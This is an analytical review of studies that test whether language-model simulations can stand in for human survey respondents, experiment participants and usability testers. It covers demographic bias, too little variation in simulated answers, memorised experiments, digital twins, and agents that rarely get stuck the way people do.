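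In Verasight's first report, the average error for demographic groups was 8 points. FlowingData quotes errors on disapproval of Trump of up to 15 points for some key groups, such as Black respondents, and 30 points for Pacific Islanders. The 30-point figure means very little, because a sample of 1,500 American adults would normally include fewer than ten Pacific Islanders, too few to show what the group thinks. The figure for Black adults is more credible, especially because Pew found large errors for the same group with a different panel and method.

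The evidence on political groups is less consistent. Pew Research Center, in a question-and-answer piece summarising the research, says models represent Republican views less accurately than Democratic ones. FiftyPlusOne, in *Why 50+1 isn't collecting "synthetic polls"*, describes a February 2026 study in which every model overestimated how favourably Americans saw Kamala Harris. But in the Verasight twins, the error was slightly larger for Democrats. Researchers can reasonably expect a lean towards Democratic views, but they can't assume that subtracting a fixed number of points from every result will correct it.

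Fewer studies cover people outside the United States, and their results are not encouraging. A dissertation at the London School of Economics, *Synthetic Participants in Behavioural Scientific Research*, compared 600 people in the United States and Egypt with 18 simulated datasets from GPT-4o-mini, Mistral Large 2 and Claude Sonnet 4. The match was considerably worse for the Egyptians. Country averages can also hide differences within a country. *The conditional superiority of fast silicon sampling* (Lam, Voo and Ma, 2026) describes an earlier study in Singapore that found simulations more accurate for "young, male, Chinese, and Christian" personas and much less accurate for Malays aged 35 to 44.

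*Large language models that replace human participants can harmfully misportray and flatten identity groups* (Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson, 2025) gives a reason to expect such errors. Much of a model's training text about a group was written by outsiders, and most text isn't labelled with its writer's identity. A model asked to answer as a blind person may therefore draw on what sighted people imagine blindness is like. To test this, Wang and colleagues ran studies with 3,200 people across 16 demographic identities. They compared answers from four models, including GPT-4, with answers from members of each group and from outsiders imitating them. For several groups, the models' answers were closer to the imitations than to the members' own answers. The models are old, but the problem with the training text remains. It is especially worrying for accessibility research, which recruits disabled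 participants to avoid relying on other people's guesses.

### Too little variation

Simulated answers also tend to vary less than real people's. In *Synthetic Replacements for Human Survey Data* (2024), Bisbee and colleagues asked GPT-3.5 Turbo to adopt American personas and rate their feelings towards social and political groups. The average ratings were often close to those in a real survey, but the ratings varied too little, and the relationships between people's characteristics and their feelings often differed. Small changes to the prompt altered the results, and so did running the same prompt three months later. GPT-3.5 Turbo is a poor guide to current models, but later models' answers also vary too little.

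Simulated answers can differ from people's answers without changing a study's conclusion. Nielsen Norman Group's *Synthetic Users vs. Human Respondents* (2026) reused a question that 604 technology and design professionals had answered. The question was about the best name for the work of studying people's needs and turning the findings into product recommendations. In February 2026, the firm put the same question to 120 simulated professionals on a commercial platform. About 70% of the people and 84% of the simulated respondents used a term related to UX (user experience). The difference was statistically significant, but the firm would have concluded from either sample that no other name has displaced UX.

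However, the simulated respondents gave far fewer distinct answers. The simulation would have been a poor way for the firm to find out which other names were in use, for example to choose search terms for a job advertisement. Researchers often ask open-ended questions to collect answers they haven't thought of.

Some of the 14-point gap may come from the method. The platform conducts simulated interviews, so its respondents often wrote longer answers than the people did. Nielsen Norman Group counted every answer that contained a UX term, and longer answers are more likely to contain one. The platform also reworded the question at times, which the firm could not prevent. The firm sells user research and training in it, so it has a reason to prefer human participants, though its main finding goes partly against that interest.

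Simulations can also misrepresent how people's answers to different questions are related. Lam and colleagues used GPT-5.4 to simulate each of the 2,012 Singaporeans in the World Values Survey 30 times, on 8 questions about immigration and 19 about ethics. The averages were moderately accurate, but the answers varied too little. The researchers then mapped the real and simulated opinions, placing two answers close together if the same people tended to give both. The two maps looked little alike. The people answered between 2017 and 2022 and the model dates from 2026, so real changes of opinion could explain some of the difference in averages, but they less plausibly explain the difference between the maps.

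A simulation can get the percentage for each survey answer right but miss which answers go together. Suppose half of a shop's customers have been scammed online, half refuse to save their card details, and these are mostly the same people. The shop could win them over by explaining how it protects cards. If a simulation got both percentages right but spread the refusals evenly among scammed and unscammed customers, the shop would miss the connection.

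Kumagae and Kaneko (2026), in *Silicon Samples Match the Answers but Not the Respondents*, measured this kind of failure directly. They took 100 questions from each of two surveys of Americans and treated each person's full set of answers as a point. For every real person, they measured the distance to the most similar simulated person. They then divided the 95th percentile of these distances by the 95th percentile of the distances between real people and their nearest real neighbours. A score of 1 means the simulated sample covers the population as well as another human sample would. Higher scores mean it leaves some real people without a close counterpart.

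| Who supplies the respondents | World Values Survey | American National Election Studies |
|---|---|---|
| Six language models | 1.20 to 1.28 | 1.28 to 1.37 |
| The same models, with each question's percentages corrected | 1.13 to 1.15 | 1.18 to 1.23 |
| Random draws from the real percentages for each question | 1.16 | 1.25 |
| A statistical model that also copies how pairs of questions are related | 1.04 | 1.09 |

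The method in the third row picks each answer separately at random, so it can create a person who goes to church every week and doesn't believe in God. Even so, it covered the real population better than any of the six models did in the main test. Once Kumagae and Kaneko corrected the models' percentages, the models did slightly better than the random draws. So the models reproduced some of the links between answers, but much less well than the simple statistical model in the last row.

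Like the lookup table, the statistical methods had access to the real answers, and Kumagae and Kaneko treat them more as reference points than as competitors. The main test also used small or cheap models with little or no reasoning. Stronger models, such as GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, came closer. In some settings, individual models matched or slightly beat the random draws, but none matched the statistical model.

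Some of the models, including Llama 3.3 70B, simulated fairly typical people but left out the unusual ones. Others simulated people unlike anyone in the survey. A usability researcher would probably notice the second problem after reading a few transcripts, but the first is harder to spot because each simulated person seems believable.

### Why group differences shrink in some studies and grow in others

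Pew found that simulated respondents exaggerate the differences between groups, while Verasight found that simulation erases those differences. Chen and colleagues' findings agree with Pew's. In one example, Americans' political views explain about 1.5% of the variation in their confidence in banks, but up to 67% in the simulated answers. They present this exaggeration as the opposite of the common worry that models flatten minorities' views.

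The two are not really opposites, because flattening can mean two different things. Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson use it for a lack of variety *within* a group, as when a model makes all Black women sound alike, whereas Verasight's twins lost the differences *between* groups. A simulation can easily lack variety within groups while exaggerating the differences between them, and the lack of variety makes the exaggeration look worse on some measures.

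If two groups of equal size have average ratings 1 point apart, and ratings within each group have a standard deviation of 1, group membership explains 20% of the variation. If a simulation reproduces both averages exactly but halves the standard deviation within each group, membership explains 50%. By this measure the simulation stereotypes heavily, even though it gets the difference between the group averages right.

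Chen and colleagues check their result with a second measure, Cramér's V, which doesn't depend on turning answers into numbers. But Cramér's V also rises when the members of each group become more alike, so neither measure can distinguish reduced variation within groups from a real exaggeration of the gap between them.

They do have more direct evidence that the gaps are too large. When they used the simulated answers to choose which segment of a population to target, the gaps between segments were two to four times their true size. The answers would have led a team to target the wrong segment in 50% to 72% of cases. On the international questions, the simulated answers also showed, in up to 41% of cases, a difference between segments that did not exist among real people. The wrong-segment figure may overstate the problem, since choosing the wrong segment matters little if the segments hardly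 differ. The false differences are more troubling, because a company might redesign a product for a group that has no special need.

Asking each persona for a single answer can by itself exaggerate differences between groups. If 60% of one group and 40% of another would say yes, the simulated figures may be 100% and 0%, widening the gap from 20 points to 100. The gap shrinks if the model gives noncommittal answers or the persona has too little effect on them, because the groups' answers then converge towards the middle, as in Verasight's experiment. This explanation is plausible but unproven, since the studies used different prompts, models and questions. *Digital Twins as Funhouse Mirrors* (2025) lists stereotyping among the distortions of digital twins, so even a more detailed description of each person may not prevent exaggeration.

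To settle this, researchers would need to report both the gap between group averages, in the original units, and the spread of answers within each group, for the same questions. Until they do, a designer who sees a large difference between simulated older and younger users can't tell how much of it is real, or assume that real users are alike when the simulation shows no difference.

### Problems with human samples

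Defenders of simulation can fairly reply that researchers are comparing it with an idealised human survey. Many companies would never pay for a random sample like Pew's and would instead buy answers from an online panel that anyone can join. Those panels also have serious problems.

Dimock describes fake respondents in such polls as increasingly sophisticated and hard to remove. They include people who only want the reward and bot farms that use AI, and they especially distort estimates for Hispanic adults and young people. Pew Research Center warns that bad actors now use AI to fake survey answers at scale. A company that rejects simulated participants may therefore still pay for some without knowing which ones.

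In *No Easy Fix for Bogus Respondents in Online Opt-In Polls*, Mercer (2026) tested three ways of removing fake respondents: matching people to voter records, asking trap questions, and using an automated service to screen people before the survey. Removing fake respondents generally improved the data, but no method solved the problem reliably. The trap questions and the screening service performed similarly and helped somewhat. All three methods made the polls slightly worse at estimating the 2024 election result. The polls already overestimated support for the Democrats, and fake respondents had offset part of that error because they tend to say they voted for the winner, Donald Trump. Opposite errors about two parties can similarly offset each other in the overall result of a simulated poll.

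This weakens the case against simulation for some uses. If a company wants a rough topline and its only alternative is a cheap panel with an error of 5 or 6 points, a simulation with an error of 6.6 points is not obviously a worse buy. But the company won't know in advance whether it will get the 6.6-point error of Verasight's twins or the 19.8-point error of Verasight's coffee study.

Bad human data also makes simulations harder to evaluate. If AI has written some of the answers in a supposedly human sample, a simulation may match them because the comparison is partly with another language model. Researchers who test simulations against cheap online panels may therefore overestimate how humanlike the simulations are. According to Pew Research Center, polls that recruit people offline through random sampling are generally immune to bogus respondents, which is a good reason to give Pew's unfavourable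 results more weight than a vendor's comparison with an online panel.

The argument that human samples are also flawed is weak for much usability research. A researcher who watches eight people try to return a pair of shoes, in person or on a video call, can see that they aren't bots, although they may still be unrepresentative.

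## Do simulated participants reproduce the results of experiments?

A simulation that predicts people's survey answers poorly could still reproduce the result of an experiment, if its answers change between conditions by as much as people's do. For example, if simulated customers rate their trust in a shop 1 point too high both with and without a countdown timer, the error disappears when the researcher subtracts one average from the other.

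### Predicting the effects of treatments

The most encouraging evidence comes from Ashokkumar, Hewitt and colleagues' *Large Language Models Can Predict the Results of Social Science Experiments* (2026). They collected 70 preregistered survey experiments on nationally representative American samples, with 469 treatment effects and 119,330 participants. Preregistration means that the original researchers recorded their plans in advance, which makes it harder to report only the results that worked. Ashokkumar and colleagues had GPT-4 simulate how Americans would respond to each version of the materials, then compared the simulated answers across versions as they would have compared real ones.

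The predicted effects correlated strongly with the real ones. Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues' earlier working paper, *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models*, reported a correlation of 0.85 on a slightly different set of effects. In the published version, GPT-4's predictions were about as accurate as pooled human forecasts. Combining the two worked better than using either alone, according to a commentary by Bickley, an economist at the Queensland University of Technology.

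But GPT-4 overestimated the effects, by a factor of about two according to Bickley. A correlation can't show this. Suppose three redesigns of a page would raise sales by 1, 2 and 3 points, and a simulation predicts 2, 4 and 6. The correlation is a perfect 1. But if a redesign has to raise sales by 4 points to pay for itself, two of them will look worthwhile and both will lose money. Halving every prediction would fix this example, but a new kind of experiment might need a different correction.

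Ashokkumar and colleagues also ran the comparison on 15 megastudies, which test many treatments at once, with 606 effects in total. The correlations were lower, though still comparable to those of pooled expert forecasts. A designer choosing between ten versions of a sign-up page faces a similar problem, because all ten are meant to produce the same outcome, so their effects are probably close together and hard to rank.

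GPT-4 was broadly accurate across demographic groups, and somewhat more accurate for white and Republican samples. The Republican result is surprising given the large errors for that group in Pew's test, but the two tests measured different things, and a model can misjudge a group's opinions while still predicting how much a message will change them.

In most of the experiments, people read something and answered questions, so the results are poor evidence about how people use a website. They are better evidence about how people respond to persuasive text, including harmful text. Ashokkumar and colleagues tested whether GPT-4 could pick out social media content likely to reduce people's intention to get a COVID vaccine. Bickley warns that a model that refuses to write such messages could still help someone choose the most effective ones from a list. A model may also be able to help someone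 choose scam messages this way.

A model can also predict an experiment's results without simulating the participants. *The AI Interviewer* cites a test in which models predicted the outcomes of 276 field experiments in economics with about 78% accuracy. That figure is hard to judge without knowing how accurate it would be to always predict the most common outcome.

### What a significant simulated result is worth

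Cui and colleagues got less favorable results when they tested models on 156 randomly selected studies from psychology and management. According to Hullman and colleagues, the models reproduced the direction and statistical significance of up to 81% of the main effects, but the sizes of the simulated and real effects correlated at only about 0.5. The models also produced significant results for up to 83% of the effects that had not been significant in people.

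Suppose a company has 200 ideas for changing its website, and 100 of them would affect what customers do. At those rates, a simulation will show a significant effect for 81 of the ideas that work and 83 of the ideas that don't. Of those 164 ideas, 49% work, slightly less than the 50% expected if the company chose ideas at random.

A significant simulated result is just as uninformative if a larger or smaller share of the company's ideas work. If that share is *p*, the chance that an idea works after a significant simulated result is 0.81*p* ÷ (0.81*p* + 0.83(1 − *p*)). The table compares this with a human experiment that detects 80% of real effects and has a false positive rate of 5%, which are conventional targets.

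| Share of ideas that work | Chance an idea works after a significant simulated result | Chance an idea works after a significant human result |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9.8% | 64% |
| 25% | 24.5% | 84% |
| 50% | 49.4% | 94% |
| 75% | 74.5% | 98% |

A simulation that finds no effect is no more informative. Simulations will reject 19 of the 100 ideas that work and 17 of the 100 that don't, so a rejected idea has a 53% chance of working.

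This is close to a worst case. Each rate is the upper end of a range across models, and the two may come from different models. If a model kept the 81% rate but gave false positives only 40% of the time, a significant result would raise the chance that an effect is real from 50% to 67%. Some of the 83% may also not be false positives, because a human study with too few participants can miss a real effect. Still, most of the null results would have to be wrong for this to make the simulations reliable.

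Significance testing is part of the problem. A difference is statistically significant if it is too large to put down to chance, given the sample size and how much the answers vary. A researcher can make a simulated sample as large as they like, and simulated answers usually vary too little, so even a trivial difference can be significant. Ranking treatments by the size of their simulated effects therefore makes more sense than counting the significant ones. The two projects can both be right, because a simulation that adds a little to every effect will rank the effects correctly while finding some where there are none.

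Simulations do worse on interactions, in which the effect of one factor depends on another, than on main effects. A designer who asks which users a change will harm is asking about an interaction. For example, a countdown timer might hurry first-time visitors but annoy regular customers. According to *Evaluating LLMs as Human Surrogates in Controlled Experiments* (2026), Cui and colleagues found that GPT-4 reproduced 73% to 81% of main effects but only 46% to 63% of interactions.

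Tasks that require participants to do more than choose an answer may be even harder to simulate. *A comparison of human and LLM-simulated participants in a writing style task* (2026) describes an experiment on inferring people's preferred writing style, in which participants wrote and edited text. GPT-4o lacked some of the biases that people showed and had others that they didn't, and the simulation led to different findings from the human experiment. The paper presents this as a cautionary tale about experimental design but does not reject simulation in general.

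### Digital twins in new studies

The tests so far compared groups of simulated participants with groups of people, but researchers can also compare each digital twin with the person it simulates. Park and colleagues' earlier interview-based twins reached 85% normalised accuracy on the General Social Survey. *Twin-2K-500* (Toubia, Gui and colleagues, 2025) built a public dataset from the answers of over 2,000 Americans to more than 500 questions. On questions held out of the prompt, twins made from this dataset averaged 72% accuracy, with partial credit for near misses, and 88% normalised accuracy. But they reproduced only about half of the experimental effects that the people showed.

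In *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) thought neither result was enough to justify using twins in research. Park and colleagues' data was not public, and outsiders couldn't tell how much the interviews overlapped with the test questions. (The later version of that study partly addresses this complaint by removing overlapping questions.) Toubia and colleagues had not checked whether their twins did better than personas with only demographic details. Both teams also used well-known surveys and experiments that the models might have seen in training.

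Peng's team included several of the people who created Twin-2K-500. They invited the original participants back for 19 new preregistered studies and gave the twins the same questions. At least one study was completed by each of 1,784 people, and the studies covered 164 outcomes, such as attitudes towards hiring algorithms and willingness to share misinformation. The team scored accuracy as 1 minus the distance between the twin's answer and its human's, as a share of the scale's range. If a person answers 5 on a scale from 1 to 7 and the twin answers 6, the accuracy is 0.833.

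| What the model knew about each person | Average accuracy | Average correlation with people's answers |
|---|---|---|
| No model, only random answers | 0.629 | 0.001 |
| Nothing | 0.734 | 0.080 |
| 14 demographic facts | 0.746 | 0.145 |
| Answers to over 500 questions | 0.748 | 0.197 |

People had spent an average of almost two and a half hours answering the original questions. Adding their answers to the demographic facts did not make the twins detectably more accurate. It did help the twins rank people, for example by how in control of their lives they felt. But a correlation of 0.197 means that the twins' answers account for about 4% of the variation in people's answers. Peng and colleagues compare it to the correlation between height and intelligence.

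Park and colleagues reported much higher correlations than Peng and colleagues, largely because they calculated them differently. They compared each person's answers with the twin's across many questions. Almost everyone rates honesty above cheating on taxes, so a twin that does the same will score well for nearly any person. Peng and colleagues calculated the correlation across people for each question, which measures how well the twins capture differences between people. A company that wants to know which customers will cancel needs this second kind of correlation.

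The twins' averages were not much better, missing the human averages by 0.35 standard deviations on a typical outcome. Peng and colleagues calculate that asking ten randomly chosen people would give about the same error. Most usability teams can afford to recruit ten people, who can also explain their answers.

The failures had a pattern. The twins scored almost perfectly on factual questions that people got wrong, and their choices were too rational. They didn't show the attraction effect, in which adding an inferior option makes a similar but better one more popular, or the compromise effect, in which people drift towards the middle option. Many subscription pages with three plans try to exploit one or both. Hullman and colleagues describe a similar tendency in studies of economic decisions, where models' choices often fit the theory of rational choice better than people's do. The twins'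 answers were also too favourable to technology, and accepted algorithmic hiring more readily than the people they were based on. A company that used twins to test reactions to a new AI product could overestimate how much its customers would like it.

These results mostly come from GPT-4.1, which was released in April 2025. Peng and colleagues also tried GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and DeepSeek, but no version had an average correlation above 0.232. Agreement was worse than usual where people might want to look good and better for questions about people's interactions with technology, which is mildly encouraging for usability research. *Science Advances* has since published the study (Scimex, *AI 'digital twins' are just 'funhouse mirrors'*), and Science News covered the research in September 2026 (Gupta, *AI agents aren't ready to replace humans in behavioral research*).

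### The dispute over Centaur

Centaur, the version of Llama fine-tuned on people's choices from 160 psychology experiments, should have an advantage over models that have encountered such experiments only in written descriptions. On the tasks that Binz and colleagues tested, it predicted people's choices better than the models psychologists had built for each task. Its internal activity also predicted people's brain scans better than the original Llama's did.

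Much of the argument about Centaur is over whether the model amounts to a theory of the mind. Pirolli (2025) writes in *Not Even Wrong* that the preprint of *Centaur* (Binz, Akata and colleagues, 2024) presented it as the first true unified model of human cognition, and that the published version toned this down. Pirolli thinks Centaur leads away from such a theory, towards a model of behaviour without cognition. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) asks whether Centaur's success reflects human thinking or only regularities in the dataset it learned from.

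A model without cognition could stand in for participants if it behaved as people do, but without a theory of cognition it is harder to know when it will stop doing so. Bowers and colleagues object that human limits don't constrain Centaur, so it can behave in ways no person would. People sometimes forget a code between seeing it on one screen and typing it on the next. If a model copies such failures only where its training data contains them, it may not produce them on a new screen.

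In *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology*, Schröder, Morgenroth and colleagues (2025) tested Centaur and three other models on unfamiliar versions of moral scenarios. They took 30 scenarios on which Dillion and colleagues had found close agreement between GPT-3.5 and people, and changed a few words in each so that the meaning changed a lot. They asked 374 Americans to rate either the original or the reworded versions from −4 (extremely unethical) to +4 (extremely ethical), and gave both versions to the models. The instructions warned that some behaviours would seem bizarre and that this was not an error.

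People thought it was wrong to close an elevator door before an elderly neighbour could get in, rating it −2.36 on average. When the neighbour was changed to an elderly mosquito, their average rose to 1.22, while GPT-4o-mini's rating rose only from −3.47 to −3.28. The model also gave almost identical positive ratings to a campaign to free wrongfully convicted prisoners and one to free *rightfully* convicted prisoners. People's average fell from 2.6 for the first campaign to −1.35 for the second.

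On average, the rewording moved people's ratings by 2.20 points, Centaur's by 1.25, the original Llama's by 1.18 and GPT-4o-mini's by 0.42. Centaur was therefore more sensitive to the changes than GPT-4o-mini, but about as sensitive as Llama, which had not been trained on psychology experiments. Centaur's correlation with human ratings fell from 0.99 on the original scenarios to 0.61 on the reworded ones.

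Thirty unusual sentences are a narrow test, and all four models are old. A stronger model may well treat a sentence about a neighbour differently from one about a mosquito. But the result contradicts the claim that Centaur can simulate behaviour in any experiment that can be described in words. Peng and colleagues also tried basing their digital twins on Centaur and got worse results than with GPT-4.1, though they suggest that Centaur's older Llama base model or their own formatting may explain this. Fine-tuning seems to have helped mainly with experiments that resemble the training data.

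### Memorised results

Language models are trained on textbooks, articles and websites that describe famous experiments and their results. A model used as a participant in one of these experiments may produce the expected behaviour because its training data described it.

To check whether GPT-4 was merely recalling the results, Ashokkumar and colleagues looked at studies that nobody had published or posted online by its training cutoff. The correlations remained high, which is good evidence that it was not. GPT-4 might still have learned what sort of result such experiments usually have, which would help it predict new experiments only if they are typical. This may also contribute to the false positives. Journals prefer to publish experiments that found an effect, so a model trained on them may predict that every treatment works.

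Researchers can also compare a classic experiment with a new one that tests the same tendency. Peng and colleagues did this with the default effect, people's tendency to stay with the option already selected. The twins showed a strong default effect in the classic version of the experiment and none in the new version. A researcher who ran only the classic version would have concluded that twins are suitable for testing preticked boxes.

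*Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal* (Bose, 2026) separated the two influences more carefully. In Asch's conformity experiment, participants say which of several lines matches another in length, after hearing other people unanimously give an obviously wrong answer. They go along with the group about a third of the time. Bose ran the experiment on three open-weight models, with either the original lines or invented strings of symbols. Some prompts told the model that it was in a replication of the Asch experiment, and others described an ordinary group task.

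None of the models conformed to any meaningful extent without the name. With the name, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B gave the group's wrong answer 83% of the time when judging lines and 39% when judging symbols. In some replies it stated the correct answer and then gave the group's answer instead. The name alone did not affect the two Llama models, but the larger one conformed 46% of the time with lines and 4% with symbols when the prompt also described it as warm, cooperative and fond of group harmony. This difference between lines and symbols is what one would expect if the model was recalling the original experiment.

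Memorisation could explain gpt-oss-120B's behaviour but, as Bose acknowledges, the name of a conformity experiment could also work as an instruction to conform. Either way, a researcher who tells a simulated participant that it is in a study of deceptive design, which human participants usually aren't told, may get the behaviour that the description suggests.

Bose's test of anchoring shows how a model can produce a human-looking average without behaving like a person. Anchoring is the tendency for a number someone has just seen to pull their estimate towards it. People's estimates typically move about half as far as the number does. On questions about real facts, the number did not influence gpt-oss-120B's estimates at all. On questions about invented quantities, its estimates moved almost as far as the number did, which is arguably sensible when the model has no other information. A study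 that used equal numbers of both kinds of question could therefore report an average close to the human one.

Tests for memorisation also go out of date, because studies that were unpublished when GPT-4 was trained may now be in the training data of newer models, along with papers that discuss them. A company testing an unreleased product avoids this problem, since its results aren't in any model's training data. But a model may have memorised famous experiments, so its score on them is a poor guide to how well it will do on the company's tests.

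## Do agents run into the usability problems that people run into?

A usability test is only useful if its participants get stuck where customers would. In the studies so far, computer-use agents get stuck too rarely, and they miss many of the problems that arise because people forget things, explore and misread labels. Models do better when a researcher asks them to predict where people will struggle, but they are then acting as reviewers rather than participants.

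### How an agent-based test works

*UXAgent* describes a system that a researcher could use to study how people buy a jacket on a shopping site. The researcher writes one sample persona and sets the demographic mix. The persona generator draws characteristics from that mix and has a language model write a full persona around them. Each time, it gives the model a randomly chosen earlier persona as an example, which keeps the descriptions from all sounding alike.

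Each agent receives a persona and an instruction to buy a jacket. A browser connector reduces the page to simplified code containing its text, links, buttons and form fields. The agent can click, type text with or without submitting it, clear a field, go back or leave the site. The software logs each action along with the agent's written plans and reasons. In the trial with 60 agents, the agents took about nine steps on average, at roughly eight seconds a step, and 45 bought a jacket.

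The five UX researchers who examined the trial could replay the sessions and question the agents. Most of them noticed that agents with non-binary personas bought fewer jackets. One suspected that the shop stocked few unisex jackets, and found a log in which an agent searched for one, opened the page for a women's jacket and left without buying anything. The cause could be a real shortage of unisex jackets in the shop or a stereotype in the model, and the log isn't enough to tell which. The same researcher also looked for a pattern in what the agents named Jake had bought, although the software had assigned the names at random.

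Logs like these are long and tedious to read. *UXCascade* (Holter, Koh and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool meant to solve this problem. It groups the agents' goals, lists the problems that came up under each goal, and shows which kinds of persona reported them. A designer can then describe a change in ordinary language, and the tool edits the page and simulates the user's next likely action on the old and new versions.

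Neither system's evaluation shows whether agents have the same difficulties as real users. *UXAgent* reports only the five researchers' opinions and does not compare the agents with human shoppers. Holter and colleagues had eight UX professionals look for problems on a specially built site, with the help of either the tool or feedback from people, and the tool performed about as well as the human feedback. But the researchers had planted the site's problems themselves, whereas companies pay for usability tests largely to find problems nobody knows about.

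### Where people get stuck and agents do not

In *Synthetic Cognitive Walkthrough*, Zhong, McDonald and Hsieh (2025) gave people and models the same tasks in a language-learning app and a travel-booking app. In a cognitive walkthrough, someone works through a task screen by screen and explains each choice, so that a researcher can judge whether a newcomer would work out what to do. Five people tested each app. GPT-4 went through each app five times and Gemini 2.5 Pro three times.

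| | People | GPT-4 | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks completed | 88.2% | 100% | 97.2% |
| Average steps per completed task | 10.4 | 7.6 | 7.5 |

The ten people identified ten points where a user might go wrong, while all sixteen model runs together identified three. Completing every task by a short route makes an agent a good assistant but a poor test participant.

Zhong and colleagues trace the gap to two differences between people and the models. When several options looked plausible, people often tried them all, while the models weighed the options and chose the most likely one. One participant who wanted a podcast opened "live", then "review", then "explore", explaining that as a new user she wanted to see what was there anyway. People also misremembered where they had seen things. One vaguely remembered seeing the weekly goal setting, perhaps under "learning plan", and went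 to the wrong place. The models made no such mistakes because they had a complete record of every screen they had visited.

Part of this comes from the set-up, because the prompt told the model to list every plausible next step, rate each one and then choose. With a simpler prompt, the model wandered more or less at random, at one point clicking an advertisement for more German courses. Researchers could also make an agent forgetful by deleting some of its record. But its mistakes would be informative only if it forgot what people forget, and researchers would need human participants to find that out. The study also had only ten participants, eight of them aged 18 to 23. Older or less practised users might have struggled more.

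An earlier system, SimUser, seems to have done much better. Zhong and colleagues report that 20 rounds of its feedback identified 80% of the problems that people had found. However, *UXAgent* points out that SimUser also simulated the app, with one agent playing the user and another playing the software. A team testing its actual menu would learn less from a simulated app.

Agents also differ from people on first-click tests, which are much simpler. Participants see a still image of a page and click where they would start a task. *What Would GPT Click* (Kuric, Demcak and Krajcovic, 2026) tested GPT-4.1 on twelve such studies that organisations had run for their own purposes, with 45 tasks and 3,431 participants. GPT-4.1 received each image, a description of the sample and a labelled list of places to click, and estimated how many people would click each one. Its predicted top choice matched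 people's in 71% of tasks, but its predicted distribution of clicks differed significantly from the real one in 53%.

The 71% is less useful than it sounds, because designers usually know where people are supposed to click and run the test mainly to find out how many click elsewhere, and where. GPT-4.1 put most of its clicks on a single spot, typically one whose label was related to the wording of the task, and often missed the second or third most popular human choice. People confused similar labels and clicked on banners they expected to lead somewhere. GPT-5.2 spread its clicks a little more widely but matched people no better. All three researchers work at UXtweak, a user-research company with an obvious interest in the result.

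### Asking a model to predict the problems

In a second experiment, Zhong and colleagues had the models go through the app and rate how confusing each screen was. These ratings did predict where people had trouble. The odds that a person found a screen confusing were 5.5 to 7.5 times higher if GPT-4 had flagged it as confusing, and 2.2 to 5.5 times higher if Gemini had. For example, if people were confused by 20% of the screens a model didn't flag (odds of 1 to 4), odds 5.5 times higher (5.5 to 4) would mean they were confused by 58% of the screens it flagged.

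The models did much worse when they saw single screens without going through the app. Only two of those six runs predicted people's trouble to a statistically significant degree. So a walkthrough by an agent can be worth running even if the agent never gets lost, because the useful output is its comments on the screens, not its success rate.

Here the model works as an expert reviewer, as usability specialists have long done alongside user tests. *From Prompts to Users* (Jirásková, 2026), a thesis at Comenius University in Bratislava, reviews the literature and recommends simulated participants for roughly this kind of work, including early inspection and checks of navigation and clarity of content. The thesis makes no comparison of its own, but it cites a GPT-4-based system that identified 73% to 77% of the usability problems in two applications. That is far more than was found by the agents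 that went through the apps as users in the first experiment by Zhong and colleagues.

Agents seem to match people less closely when the problems affect some users more than others. GenderMag is a method for finding gender-related usability problems, in which evaluators go through an interface as a persona with a particular cognitive style. Geuenich, Joublin and Ceravola compared three agents using the method with three workshops of nine people in total. On three ordinary interfaces, the agents and the workshops found many of the same general problems, though the agents rated them as more severe. On a fourth, which had deliberate gender-related flaws, the gender-related problems they found overlapped little, and each group found some that the other missed.

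The people in the workshops were also imagining someone else's difficulties, so the study doesn't show which list was closer to what users would experience, but it is a reasonable argument for using both. *Grounding Persona-Driven Usability Simulation in Established Standards* (Touir, Ktata and Soui) has the same limitation, because it checked agents' reports on 45 prototypes against problems labelled by experts, who can also be wrong about users. Adding a second agent to verify the evidence raised the share of reports that matched an expert's label from 75% to 91%, which would save a designer from chasing many imaginary problems.

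A model can also review a recording of a real person using a website. MeasuringU gave ChatGPT-5.4 Thinking and Gemini 3 Flash Thinking a six-minute video of someone trying to book a sushi restaurant. Four human researchers watched the same video and found nine problems between them. Over four runs each, ChatGPT found five of the nine and Gemini found four.

The models also listed eleven problems that none of the researchers had listed. Some may be real, but one was that the participant had set the time to 5:10, which the task allowed. Someone has to check all eleven, which uses up some of the time saved. This test used only one video, and even a perfect score would not have shown that a model can replace the participant, because a real person had to get lost among the 86 cuisines before the models could report it.

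### Why a hundred agents are not a hundred users

Usability researchers often test with only about five people. They usually justify this with a formula by Jakob Nielsen and Thomas Landauer, *P* = 1 − (1 − *L*)^*n*, where *L* is the share of problems that one participant finds, *n* is the number of participants, and *P* is the share that they find together. If each participant has a 31% chance of finding a problem, each has a 69% chance of missing it. The chance that all five miss it is 0.69^5, or about 16%, so five people should find about 84% of the problems.

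In *AI Personas for UX Research in Large Scale Retail*, Sharma, Phatak and colleagues at Walmart argue that the formula for how many new problems each additional participant finds "extends naturally" to simulated participants. A few personas could then cover as much as a traditional study. Their evidence is that 16 personas raised the same main themes as 150 people, but this does not test the formula because it does not show how many new problems each additional persona found.

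The formula assumes that participants are independent, so one person missing a problem doesn't make the next person more likely to miss it. Agents that run on the same model share its knowledge and blind spots. The table shows how much this could matter. In every column, a single participant finds 31% of the problems. In the third column, the agents are independent except that 40% of the problems are invisible to all of them. In the last column, they all behave identically.

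| Participants | Independent people | Agents with shared blind spots | Identical agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 31% | 31% | 31% |
| 5 | 84% | 58% | 31% |
| 10 | 98% | 60% | 31% |
| 100 | Nearly 100% | 60% | 31% |

The last column is an extreme case, but one of the tests by Kuric and colleagues came close to it. They simulated participants one at a time, each with a profile that matched the original sample. As a group, the real participants clicked on an average of nine different places per task, while the simulated ones clicked on 1.16, so on most tasks they all clicked on the same thing. Asking the model to estimate the clicks of a whole population at once produced more variety, but those estimates are all one model's guesses, and asking for a larger population doesn't make them independent.

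Some agents can't run into certain usability problems because of how their software works. The version of *UXAgent* described above gives its agents the page's code without images or layout, and has no scrolling action. Its agents therefore can't overlook a button because it is at the bottom of a long page, or mistake a pale grey button for one that doesn't work. For such a problem, *L* is zero, so the chance of finding it, 1 − (1 − 0)^*n*, is zero however many agents a company runs.

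Using several models helps only if they miss different problems. In the walkthrough study, two models from different companies still found only three problems in total.

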